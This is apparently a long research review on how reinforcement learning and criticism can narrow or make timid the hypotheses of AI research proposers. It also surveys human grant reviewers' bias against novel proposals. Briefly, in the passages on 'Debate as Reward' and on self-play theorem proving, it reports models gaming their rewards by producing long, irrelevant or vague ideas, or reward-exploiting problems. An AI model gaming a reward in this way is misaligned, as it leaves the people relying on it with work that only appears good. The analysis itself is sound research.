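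With λ = 4.5, this makes a model less cautious than intended, since it learns to give answers that are only 50–82% likely to be right. With a mild penalty such as λ = 0.25, for which the threshold should be 20%, it makes the model more cautious than intended. The distortion appears when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, and disappears when answers are common and groups are large.

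The same cancellation can remove a bonus for boldness. Suppose a group contains one well-supported bold claim, which survives with probability 0.44 and scores 8 if it does, and seven safe claims, which each score 1 if they survive. With λ = 1, the average reward is 2.96 for the bold claim and 0.815 for a safe one. If all seven safe claims survive, the bold claim's advantage is +2.65 when it survives and −2.65 when it is refuted, so the size of the bonus has no effect. Over all possible outcomes for the group, its average advantage is −0.05, compared with +1.88 if the training program subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. However large the bonus, the claim would have to survive about 45% of the time for training to make the proposer more likely to produce it.

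In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem they call the abstention trap. They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on factual questions, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, and drew eight responses per question. When a group of eight contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining always scores higher. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, normalizing rewards within the group gives each abstention +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, and these figures would be the same if the reward for an error were −0.1. Early in training, most of the groups that could influence abstention were of this kind. In runs with a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question, after which every reward was identical and learning stopped.

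This caution may have been less of a mistake than Gao and colleagues suggest. They compare the fixed rewards with their own method, a two-stage schedule that delays most of the pressure to abstain. On one benchmark, the Llama model trained with fixed rewards gave 34.9% correct and 11.5% wrong answers, so it scored 23.4 points per hundred questions under the rule it was trained on, while their method scored 26.0. The Qwen model trained with fixed rewards looked overcautious, with 11.9% correct and 5.1% wrong answers, but it scored 6.8 points and their method scored 2.1. The runs that ended in total abstention are stronger evidence of a trap, because they scored zero, which is worse than any of these results.

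The proposer's bonus for a surviving bold claim has no effect when the critic refutes every bold claim in a group and the safe ones survive. If four of eight claims are bold and each bold claim independently survives with probability 0.185, this happens in 44% of groups.

### Narrowing without any penalty

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's outputs when errors carry no special penalty. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether, say, the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Researchers measure success at one attempt, called pass@1, and the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt,

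pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that the model solves with probability p = 0.01 per attempt adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model will solve it within 256 attempts 92% of the time. Training that makes the model more reliable on easy problems but loses such rare solutions will therefore raise pass@1 and lower pass@256.

Yue and colleagues published the first large-scale evidence of this in 2025. Across six training algorithms, the trained models did better than the originals at small k but worse once k reached the tens or hundreds. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, its pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

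Some reports of the pattern are weaker evidence than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, and calls this result "decisive". But the pass@64 values equal 20/30 and 19/30, so the fall may be due to a single problem.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, suggests how training can lose rare correct solutions, which bears closely on bold hypotheses. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 92.3% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. Those groups do nothing to reinforce the rare solution, while updates on other problems keep changing the shared parameters, so the solution can disappear before training ever rewards it. In a study of 3,000 problems, ordinary GRPO lost solutions mainly on problems the original model had rarely solved.

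Suppose that a proposer makes a well-supported bold claim once in a hundred attempts, and that the claim survives criticism 44% of the time. Then only 3.5% of groups of eight attempts will contain a surviving copy of the claim, so the proposer can stop making it even if refuted claims carry no penalty.

Success over many attempts is still an imperfect measure of diversity, because it depends only on how often a model is right, not on how varied its answers are. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, compared GRPO with a simpler method that retrains a model on its own correct solutions. The wording of correct solutions was about 15% less varied after GRPO, but pass@8 and pass@32 did not detectably differ. They also found that GRPO made a model's word choices less random, but note that another group found the opposite. Narrowing is therefore common but not universal,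 and nobody has yet isolated the conditions that determine when it happens.

### The dispute over the cause

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, to overtraining. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its success rate is probably not far from 1/8, and pass@256 is already so close to 1 that more training on the problem cannot raise it. Continued training still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already prefers. In their run, the share of training spent on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable, so pass@256 can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems.

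In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame the anchor. After training with the usual KL anchor or with none, their models could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. KL divergence depends on which model's outputs it averages over. The usual version averages over the new model's outputs, and the alternative averages over the original's. (Papers disagree about which to call "forward" and which "reverse".) If the original model proposes bold claims 20% of the time and the new one never does, the usual penalty is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22, while the alternative penalty is infinite. Li and colleagues report that anchors that preserve coverage in this way improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

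The alternative has limits. Che and colleagues agree that it would stop the answering probability from reaching zero, but the minimum it guarantees is proportional to β and so can be very small. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that an anchor of fixed strength cannot prevent concentration on one strategy if that strategy's reward is far enough ahead of the others. They saw accuracy drop abruptly late in training under five recipes, including one with a kind of anchor that Li and colleagues recommend. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. This method uses the coverage-preserving version of KL, but the model's outputs still become less varied, perhaps because learning from the copy makes words such as "wait" and "maybe" less likely.

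Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trace the problem to the objective. The reward depends only on the total probability of correct answers, so a model that always uses one correct method scores as well as a model that uses ten. Which methods last then depends on chance. If a model uses one correct method 60% of the time and another 30%, a group of eight answers contains on average 4.8 examples of the first and 2.4 of the second. Every correct example gets the same advantage, so the more common method receives twice as much reinforcement and becomes even more common. In a small artificial task where several correct outputs started out equally likely, training settled on an arbitrary one.

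The objective looks like the most basic of these causes, because Lochab and colleagues produced the collapse without an anchor, and a better anchor or a shorter run only limits how far the collapse goes. But their account explains why a model loses some correct methods for a problem while keeping others, and that loss alone would leave pass@k unchanged. Explaining why whole problems become unsolvable also requires something like the rare solutions that Zhou describes.

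Punishing failures does not always narrow a model's outputs. When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts failed, so that it could learn only from its failures, its pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. In mathematics, probability removed from a wrong answer must go to other attempts at the same problem, some of which may be right. A proposer can instead move that probability to a safe claim.

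## What has been observed in AI research agents

Nobody appears to have published a direct test for timidity. Such a test would train several copies of a proposer under different refutation penalties and compare how novel and bold their hypotheses were. The available evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

*TIGER* (2026), one of the closest designs, trains a model to propose research ideas and subtracts points when a fixed judge finds that an idea invents a gap in the literature, repeats existing work or lacks coherence. One variant removes the judge, which allows a comparison with and without penalties. But because the judge penalises repetition, it discourages safe ideas as well as careless ones, so removing it would not isolate the effect of refutation.

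In *Debate as Reward*, the model found several ways to score well without producing good ideas. Some of its ideas became extremely long, some were specific but irrelevant, and others stayed vague and generic, which is a different fault from timidity.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an idea generator called LDC, which has an adjustable emphasis on novelty. Raising this setting from 1.0 to 4.0 increased the novelty score from 6.4 to 7.3 and lowered the feasibility score from 6.1 to 4.9. If critics mostly refute infeasible ideas, penalizing a proposer for refuted ideas should push it towards more feasible and less novel ones, but this is a guess.

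### Training a model on the results of its ideas

The nearest evidence comes from *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), in which Si, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, to suggest improvements to two programs. One program trains a small language model from scratch for 25 minutes, and success means a lower loss (prediction error). The other uses GRPO to teach mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and success means higher accuracy on test problems. For each suggestion, a coding model rewrote the program and a cluster of processors ran the new version.

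Si and colleagues trained the proposer with GRPO, using groups of 256 suggestions for the mathematics task and 128 for the language-model task. The reward was accuracy on the mathematics task and 1/loss on the language-model task, and a suggestion received zero if its code failed to run. The system had no critic and no explicit λ, but the zero acted as a penalty because every suggestion that ran received a positive reward.

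The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training on the mathematics task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the language-model task. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend, although there was room to improve. On a timed version of the language-model task, the original program took 35.9 minutes to reach a set loss, the best program from a separate search by Si and colleagues took 19.7 minutes, and the human record was 2.1 minutes.

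The model's reasoning before each suggestion quickly became shorter, while the suggestions stayed about the same length. On the language-model task, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of the 128 suggestions at the start and 119 at the end. One was to replace RMSNorm, a method of rescaling the numbers inside a network, with the older LayerNorm. The other was to average the network's weights over successive points in training. Both ideas are precise, easy to test and familiar to engineers, as timid proposals would be, although Si and colleagues did not measure how predictable the results of testing them were. Weight averaging was a reasonable idea, since the best program from the separate search combined it with other changes.

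### What the average reward hides

The rise in average reward does not show that the ideas improved. On both tasks, the trained proposer would have earned more by leaving the program unchanged. The unchanged language-model program has a loss of 3.255 and so earns 0.307, while the proposer averaged 0.246. On the mathematics task, the unchanged program scores 0.480 and the proposer 0.343. If every language-model suggestion that ran had only matched the unchanged program, an increase in the share that ran from 63% to 80% would account for the rise in average reward from 0.194 to 0.246.

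The language-model reward also gave the proposer little reason to look for a breakthrough. The lowest loss in the separate search, 3.141, earns a reward of 0.318, only 0.011 more than the 0.307 for the unchanged program. Code that fails to run earns nothing. An idea as good as the best one in the search was therefore worth suggesting only if its code ran at least 96% as often as the code for a harmless change.

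GRPO's normalisation does not correct this. Suppose that 80% of the suggestions in a large group run and match the unchanged program, and the rest fail. Each matching suggestion would get an advantage of +0.50, an idea as good as the search's best would get +0.59, and each failure would get −2.00. Training on these advantages mostly teaches the model to avoid code that might crash.

The mathematics task gave larger rewards for good ideas. The best accuracy in the search was 69.4%, so an idea of that quality was worth suggesting if it ran at least 69% as often as a harmless change. The proposer's reasoning still became shorter, and its best reward showed no upward trend.

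### Why the suggestions became simpler

One explanation is that the coding model could not build the complicated ideas. During the first 20 rounds, ideas that followed the longest reasoning ran less often than ideas that followed the shortest. Si and colleagues infer that longer reasoning goes with more complex ideas, and report that most coding errors involved complicated changes or software packages their system did not support.

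In another of their tests, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas for the mathematics task ran when it coded them itself, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 coded them. So at least 42 of every 58 ideas that failed with GPT-5 ran when Claude coded them. Giving such an idea a zero resembles a false refutation, although an idea that runs may still be useless. If these failures are more common among complicated ideas, the coder has a similar effect to the critic in the earlier table that wrongly refuted 40% of true bold claims but few true safe ones.

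Alternatively, the objective may have caused the narrowing, because it rewards the average suggestion and not the best. Reinforcement learning also narrows models' outputs in mathematics, where the checker seldom makes mistakes, so a better coder would not necessarily have prevented it here. The separate search kept the best earlier ideas and prompted the model for variations on them without retraining it. It found better programs, but it used stronger models, so the difference may not be due to the method. Two of its three models stopped improving early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a simplification of GRPO that worked well and used it in every later round.

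The proposer may also have started with too little variety, since the two simple ideas already made up 40% of its suggestions before training. The mechanism that Lochab and colleagues describe tends to make such an early lead grow.

These explanations can all be partly right. The model's initial habits probably explain which ideas won, and the zeros for failed code explain why the winners were simple. The best reward did not rise on the mathematics task, even though good ideas earned much more there, which suggests that the objective mattered too. Repeating the training with failed runs excluded from each group would show how much of the narrowing came from the zeros, but Si and colleagues do not report trying this.

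Three remedies were tried on the mathematics task. Adding earlier suggestions and their results to the prompt brought no significant improvement. A bonus of up to 0.3 for longer output stopped the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose. A penalty for sharing words with the previous round's ideas kept the overlap steady. The reward for effectiveness still rose with this penalty, but not markedly more than in the main run.

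Si and colleagues stopped all three runs early, so the results are weak evidence that these remedies fail. The overlap penalty may be more promising than they suggest, because it maintained variety with no obvious drawback. However, a proposer could avoid the penalty by rewording the same idea.

### Similar ideas before any such training

A proposer's hypotheses may be similar even before anyone penalises it for refuted ones. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 models for hypotheses, giving them the research puzzles and background from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. It compared the answers using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The 19 ordinary chat models produced the most similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem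 at length before answering, produced hypotheses that differed more from one another and from those of the human authors.

All 26 models proposed null hypotheses less often than the human authors, who seldom proposed them either. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because scientists rarely publish null results, so the models saw few of them in training. A prediction of no effect can be bold when researchers in the field expect an effect. If a proposer trained with a refutation penalty never makes such predictions, the penalty may not be the reason. An experimenter would have to check whether the model made them before it was trained with the penalty.

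These results suggest another way Si and colleagues' training may have narrowed the suggestions. If longer reasoning helps a model find less common ideas, training that shortens its reasoning will reduce variety, however each idea is rewarded. But the reasoning and chat models differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that reasoning length was responsible.

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models from four providers produced similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. They attribute this to training on human preferences, which most chat models receive and which favours familiar answers. The result is consistent with this explanation but does not test it, since models trained on much the same literature might produce similar hypotheses anyway. They also argue that a critic cannot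 restore the lost variety, because it only selects among ideas the model has already produced.

### Criticism without training

Critics can do more than select among hypotheses. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental results. Each explanation is a chain of causes from an initiating event to the observed result. The researchers kept the opening hypotheses fixed and ran the rest of the process with no critique, one round of critique, or up to five rounds. They asked a language model whether corresponding hypotheses from different runs described the same mechanism.

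The first round of critique changed a large share of the mechanisms. Compared with repeat runs at the same setting, it added 34.5 percentage points to the share of pairs with different mechanisms, while going from one round to five added only 1.3 points. The proposer conceded 61% of the critic's 332 demands.

Critique also made the outcome less predictable. Repeat runs from the same opening hypotheses always ended with the same mechanisms when there was no critique, but after one round of it, 58% to 76% of the pairs differed between runs. So the critic did not push every run towards one standard answer. Byun and colleagues did not measure whether the revised hypotheses were safer. A proposer that concedes most demands may be correcting mistakes, giving up surprising claims, or both.

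Their study also gives a reason to be cautious about similarity scores. When they replaced the initiating event in a causal chain, a language-model judge classified 83% of the altered pairs as different mechanisms, but comparing embeddings distinguished only 8%. Bao and colleagues' embeddings may therefore have treated some different hypotheses as similar. That alone would not explain why chat models' hypotheses were more alike than reasoning models', because both were measured the same way.

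*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) gives a small example of criticism narrowing output. Agents listed the weaknesses of machine-learning papers, and a judge agent scored each list and returned low-scoring lists for revision. The researchers compared the agents' lists with the weaknesses named by the papers' authors and reviewers.

With the small model Llama 3 8B, the agents found 53.8% of the known weaknesses when given this feedback, down from 66.5% without it. The share of their points that matched a known weakness rose from 36.6% to 44.8%. Al Azher and colleagues think the feedback made the model refine its existing points instead of looking for new ones.

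The higher match rate may not be an improvement. The researchers acknowledge that the reference lists were incomplete, so a point that matched nothing could be a mistake or a valid weakness that no reviewer had noticed. Feedback that removed either kind would raise the match rate. Using nine agents instead of three, without feedback, also reduced coverage, to 49.8%, so this small model may simply handle complicated instructions poorly.

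With the stronger GPT-4o mini, one round of feedback improved most quality scores and a second round lowered most of them. For the agent that imitated a peer reviewer, the originality score rose from 7.25 to 7.48, then fell to 6.92. GPT-4o mini also assigned the scores, so they partly reflect its own biases. None of these agents received a reward or any training, so the drop in coverage shows that criticism can narrow output even when the model has not learned to avoid refutation.

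A model can also repeat itself when repetition does not help its hypotheses survive. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a generator whose hypotheses are tested statistically. Without an instruction to be novel, it kept proposing variations on the two or three most obvious patterns in the data, and it found 40–45% fewer significant hypotheses than with the instruction. Because the repetition led to fewer successful hypotheses, it seems to be a tendency of the model and not a response to the tests.

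Results for larger groups of agents are mixed. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) reports that larger groups and longer discussions produced more varied ideas, and that more varied critics produced more feasible ones. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Chen, Tong and colleagues found that groups led by a senior agent clustered around conventional ideas.

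### Training against an opponent without narrowing

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a judge at the same time. The generator received the title of a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and wrote an abstract for it. The judge learned to distinguish real abstracts from generated ones, and the generator's reward was the probability the judge gave to its abstract being real.

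When biomedical researchers saw a real and a generated abstract side by side, they mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before the generator was trained. Bou and colleagues read a sample of the abstracts and found that later ones were more specific, with hypotheses based on preliminary findings and experiments to rule out other explanations. The generator had seen only the title, so it must have made up the preliminary findings. The added detail made the abstracts more convincing, but it does not show that the hypotheses were bolder.

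Bou and colleagues measured diversity on a different task, in which the generator wrote research abstracts without being told that the real ones were all biomedical. When the judge was a fixed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 125 of the generator's 128 abstracts ended up being about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, diversity fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

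A likely reason is that a learning judge soon learns to detect a repeated theme and stops giving it a high reward. Under a fixed judge, the theme can keep earning the same reward indefinitely, as LayerNorm could in Si and colleagues' experiment. But the difference in diversity may not be due to learning alone, because the two judges also differed in other ways. The fixed judge was a different model that compared two abstracts at a time and gave a reward of 0 or 1, while the learning judge scored each abstract separately on a continuous scale.

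Training that gives the highest reward to text that looks like a real abstract does not encourage boldness, even if the judge keeps learning. The best strategy is to propose the kinds of research that scientists already propose, which could lead to a wide variety of safe ideas.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a related remedy in theorem proving, where one model generates problems and another tries to solve them. When the first model's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it tended to converge on problems that exploited the reward. Adding a third model's rating to the reward helped prevent this.

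In HypoForge, feedback from the scoring agent appeared to broaden the output. Qian and colleagues report that the system's hypotheses covered 64.8% of the reference hypotheses with this feedback and 49.1% without it. The result with feedback varied by about 14 percentage points across three runs, so part of the gap may be chance. The measure also rewards matching hypotheses that people had already written down, so a timid proposer could score well on it.

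The scoring rule itself favours safe hypotheses. Each hypothesis receives

score = F × T × V × (E × C × S × N)^(1/4),

where F, T and V are 0 or 1 for falsifiability, consistency with theory and empirical verifiability. E, C, S and N run from 0 to 1 for empirical grounding, causal plausibility, clarity of structure and novelty. Halving the novelty score lowers the total by only 16%, but a hypothesis that the scoring agent judges inconsistent with theory gets zero, however novel it is. A proposer that learned from this score would have good reason to avoid the very predictions that Popper most wanted tested.

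## Whether grant and journal reviewers penalise novelty

Several research groups have measured how human peer reviewers treat unfamiliar hypotheses. In most of the grant studies, novel proposals do worse than comparable conventional ones, but in a study of 49 journals, novel manuscripts do somewhat better.

### A randomised grant competition

*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) describes the nearest thing to a controlled test, a competition the researchers helped run at a leading American medical school. The school invited hypotheses about an endocrine (hormonal) disease and received 150 short proposals. The twelve best each earned $2,500 and helped set the topics for a second round worth $1 million.

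The researchers recruited 142 members of the school's faculty as evaluators. They randomly divided the proposals into ten sets of 15 and randomly assigned one set to each evaluator, which produced 2,130 proposal-evaluator pairs. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with keywords from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical articles. A proposal's novelty is the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 22 million articles. A proposal with 12 keywords, about the average, has 66 pairs. If seven of them are new, its novelty is 7/66, or about 0.11, which is one standard deviation in this competition. The most novel proposal scored 0.47.

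A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points, which would move it down about seven places out of 150, or 4.5 percentile points. Scores fell almost linearly as novelty increased, with a slightly steeper drop at high levels of novelty.

The published version, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), reported a different relationship between novelty and scores in the same competition. Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty. A straight line fitted to the data fell by 2.67 points between the least and the most novel proposal.

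Changes in the analysis probably explain the difference. In the working paper, the researchers used the share of new pairs directly and drew the curve from all 2,130 proposal-evaluator pairs. For the article, they used each proposal's rank by that share, which spreads out proposals with similar shares and pulls in the outliers. They also wanted to control for applicants' publication records, which they had only for applicants who worked at the host university, so they used only 689 of the proposal-evaluator pairs.

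The later shape is less certain than it would be if the 689 pairs were independent. With about 14 scores per proposal, they cover roughly 49 proposals, so the most novel fifth contains about ten. Fourteen scores give a precise estimate of how good evaluators thought one proposal was, but they count as only one observation of the effect of novelty.

The size of the penalty also depends on the controls. When Boudreau and colleagues dropped them all, scores fell by only 0.25 points from the least to the most novel proposal (standard error 0.20), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and equals about 0.07 points per standard deviation. The working paper's estimate without controls was larger, at about 0.17 points, and statistically significant.

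Adding controls made the novelty penalty bigger, which Boudreau and colleagues find reassuring because a spurious penalty would be more likely to shrink. With the controls, novel proposals scored clearly lower than proposals that matched them in topic, format and the author's record. Without them, novel proposals scored only a little lower than proposals in general, so a proposer rewarded on the raw score would have had little reason to avoid novelty.

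### Feasibility, self-interest and error

Evaluators may have marked novel proposals down because they doubted that the research could be done. They also rated each proposal's feasibility from 1 to 10, and when the researchers controlled for these ratings in the working paper, the penalty shrank by 23%. That figure may overstate the role of feasibility, because an evaluator who dislikes a proposal may give it low marks for everything. When the researchers replaced each evaluator's own feasibility rating with the average rating for the proposal, they could explain 41% of the variation in scores, down from 56%.

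Another possibility is that evaluators were protecting their own research from rivals. If so, those who worked close to a proposal's topic should have treated novelty differently from those who worked far from it. Boudreau and colleagues measured this distance by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's publications, and found no significant difference in either version. But the test in the article was weak, because its estimate of −0.38 had a standard error of 1.06, which leaves room for a large effect in either direction.

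Evaluators also scored proposals in their own area about one point lower than proposals far from it, whether or not the proposals were novel. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more faults.

They attribute the novelty penalty to experts misjudging unfamiliar ideas by applying rules that work only for familiar ones. They reached this explanation largely by elimination, and they acknowledge that novel proposals may be worse on average, since nobody can observe a proposal's true value. Lee Fleming's earlier study of patents found that unusual combinations of technologies were less successful on average, but their results varied more and included more breakthroughs. An evaluator who scored each proposal by its expected outcome would be right to mark down novel ones.

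Boudreau and colleagues argue that if scores reflected true quality, the scores of novel proposals should have varied more, and they did not. This argument is not convincing, because evaluators who agree that a project is unlikely to succeed can all give it the same low score, however widely its possible results vary.

The competition's results may not fully apply elsewhere. The organisers had asked for unconventional ideas, so evaluators may have been more welcoming than an ordinary panel. Also, rare pairs of keywords indicate novelty rather than boldness, so a safe claim about a new compound could score high.

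### Applicants with a record of novel research

Other researchers have studied real funding programmes, in which reviewers know who is applying. In *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) analysed all 255 applications made between 2008 and 2012 to SINERGIA, a Swiss programme for ambitious collaborative research. They measured the novelty of the applicants' earlier work, not of the proposals. A scientist counted as novel if, in the previous three years, they had published an article citing two journals that had never been cited together before, and at least 20 later articles cited the same pair within five years.

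After adjustment for the team's publications, citations, earlier grants and other characteristics, applications led by a novel scientist scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale and were 31 percentage points less likely to be funded. The unadjusted funding gap is smaller. Of the 35 applications with a novel leader, 29% (about 10) won funding, compared with 47% (about 104) of the other 220.

Applications in which up to a third of the applicants were novel did about as well as those with no novel applicants, while applications in which more than two-thirds were novel received grades 0.96 points lower.

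The result is more troubling because it counts only new combinations that other scientists took up, which means reviewers marked down people whose unusual work turned out to be useful. However, much of that use came after the reviewers had made their decision. It is also unclear what they were reacting to. A scientist who has published a novel paper may submit a conventional proposal, and reviewers may dislike something else that such applicants have in common, such as a record spread over several fields.

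The European Research Council, which uses panels of scientists to choose the research it funds, shows a similar pattern. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) reports a finding by Reinhilde Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan that applicants who had published risky research were less likely to win the council's grants than applicants who had not. This was true of early-career researchers and even of researchers with highly cited papers. As in the Swiss study, the measure describes applicants' past work, and their proposals may have been more or less risky.

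### How reviewers weigh risks against benefits

A reviewer may admire a new idea and still reject the proposal because something might go wrong. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested this with 605 experienced grant reviewers. The reviewers scored imaginary NIH applications from 1 (best) to 9 after reading short summaries written as if by a colleague on the panel. Each reviewer scored one application with no weaknesses and another with a moderate risk in the lead scientist's experience, the research plan, or both. All the summaries described the idea as equally novel.

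The riskier application got a worse score from 65% of reviewers when the risk lay with the scientist, 79% when it lay with the plan and 88% when it lay with both. Reviewers' opinion of the idea also mattered less when there was a risk. For the application with no weaknesses, each point worse on the innovation scale multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by 2.24. For the application with a risky plan, the factor in the same model was about 0.85, so a more innovative idea no longer helped.

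Gallo and Schmaling also expected reviewers who were more comfortable with risk to be more forgiving, but their measure of risk tolerance did not predict overall scores. That measure was a personality questionnaire on openness to experience. A person can enjoy new art and ideas without wanting to risk public money, so the null result may reflect the choice of questionnaire. Fewer than one in twelve of the scientists they contacted completed the study, so those who did may also have been unusual.

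The conclusion that risks count for more than strengths needs some caution, because the researchers varied only the risks. They also described the risks in more detail. The summaries included a "high potential for translational impact" without specifying it, whereas the risky plan had a concrete defect. If the first experiments revealed toxic effects, the rest of the project could not go ahead. A good critic ought to notice such a defect. Reviewers might have been more willing to overlook it if the summary had described the possible benefit just as concretely.

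Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a plan for a field experiment covering 532 reviews of 133 real proposals. Three reviewers of each proposal use the funder's usual form. Before filling in the same form, the fourth lists the project's possible outcomes and gives each a value from 0 to 10 and a probability. The project's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

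Suppose a reviewer gives one project a 20% chance of an outcome worth 10, and another a 90% chance of an outcome worth 2. Their expected values are 2.0 and 1.8. If the reviewer still gives the second project the better overall score, the reason is probably risk aversion, since pessimism about the first project would already have lowered the reviewer's estimate of its chances.

The registration, last updated in October 2025, describes the design and gives no results. One weakness of the design is that the new form goes to whichever reviewer joins last, and late reviewers may differ from early ones. That would affect comparisons between the two forms, but not a comparison between the two parts of the new form, because the same person completes both.

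### When reviewers see other reviewers' scores

Grant reviewers often learn what their colleagues think before they settle on a score. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied the effect of this in two real grant competitions, with 369 evaluators from seven universities, 97 projects and 761 evaluator-project pairs. After the evaluators had scored a project, the researchers showed them scores from other reviewers, controlling whether these were higher or lower than the evaluator's own, and let them revise their scores.

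Evaluators who saw lower scores from other reviewers reduced their own by more than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. Their written explanations differed too. Those who had seen lower scores went back to the proposal and looked for weaknesses, while those who had seen similar or higher scores wrote less and tended to write about their confidence in their own judgement or their agreement with the others. Lane and colleagues infer that reviewers worry more about funding a bad project than about missing a good one.

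These evaluators are the closest human parallel to an AI critic rewarded for refutations, although nobody paid them to find faults. In both cases, criticism prompts a search for more criticism, but there is no equivalent search for merits after praise. The parallel is imperfect because the evaluators saw only numbers, whereas an AI critic usually gives reasons that a proposer or judge can check.

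Reviewers' tendency to follow low scores harms novel projects only if it lowers their scores more than others'. This would happen if novel projects divided opinion. Suppose two reviewers both give one project a 6, but give another a 9 and a 3, so that each project averages 6. After seeing each other's scores, the reviewer who gave the 9 lowers it by two points, and the one who gave the 3 raises it by only one. The divisive project now averages 5.5, while the other stays at 6. But Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement about novel proposals than about others. If that holds generally, the effect that Lane and colleagues found would penalise controversial projects, and novel ones only when they are also controversial.

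Funding agencies can penalise controversial projects even when reviewers never see each other's scores. The NIH ranks applications mainly by their average score, so a project that half the panel loves and half dislikes has no advantage over one that everybody finds acceptable. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested whether biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants would choose projects this way. Each participant saw sets of four real project summaries, each with 30 invented review scores, and ranked the projects for funding.

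The participants preferred projects with better average scores, but they also preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed. They would accept an average 0.1 points worse if the variance was 1 higher. If all the reviewers of one project give it a 5, and half the reviewers of another give it a 3 and half a 7, the second has a variance of 4, so the participants would choose it even if its average were up to 0.4 points worse. The preference for disagreement was stronger among participants who ranked projects close to their own field. Carson and colleagues estimate that following the whole sample's preferences would reverse about 5% of funding decisions, and following these specialists' preferences would reverse about 10%.

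Carson and colleagues also found that bad scores did not count for much more than good ones, which seems to conflict with the experiment by Lane and colleagues. The difference may be due to the task, since Carson and colleagues asked people to choose among projects that others had already reviewed, while Lane and colleagues asked reviewers to reconsider their own verdicts. Reviewers may feel embarrassed about having missed a fault, which would not affect people who had not yet given a verdict.

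These results are encouraging for bold work, but the choices were hypothetical. In a separate experiment, participants who had to cut their budget tended to drop the projects that reviewers disagreed about most. Disagreement is also at best an indirect sign of novelty, since a proposal can divide a panel because it is original or because only some reviewers have spotted a mistake.

### Journals that prefer novel papers

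The main evidence against a general penalty comes from *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022), which analyses review records for 27,323 accepted and rejected manuscripts from 49 journals. Two of the journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, publish biology, and the other 47 cover the physical sciences.

Teplitskiy and colleagues measured novelty by looking for unusual combinations of journals in each manuscript's reference list. For every pair of journals they calculated

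z = (observed number of papers citing both − expected number) / standard deviation of the expected number.

The expected number comes from simulations that shuffle citations at random while keeping each journal's total the same. If the simulations average 100 papers a year citing both journals, with a standard deviation of 10, and only 60 papers actually do, then z is −4 and the pair is unusual. A manuscript has one z-score for each pair of journals it cites. Its novelty depends on the 10th percentile of these scores, which reflects its most unusual combinations. The median separately measures conventionality, or how ordinary most of its combinations are.

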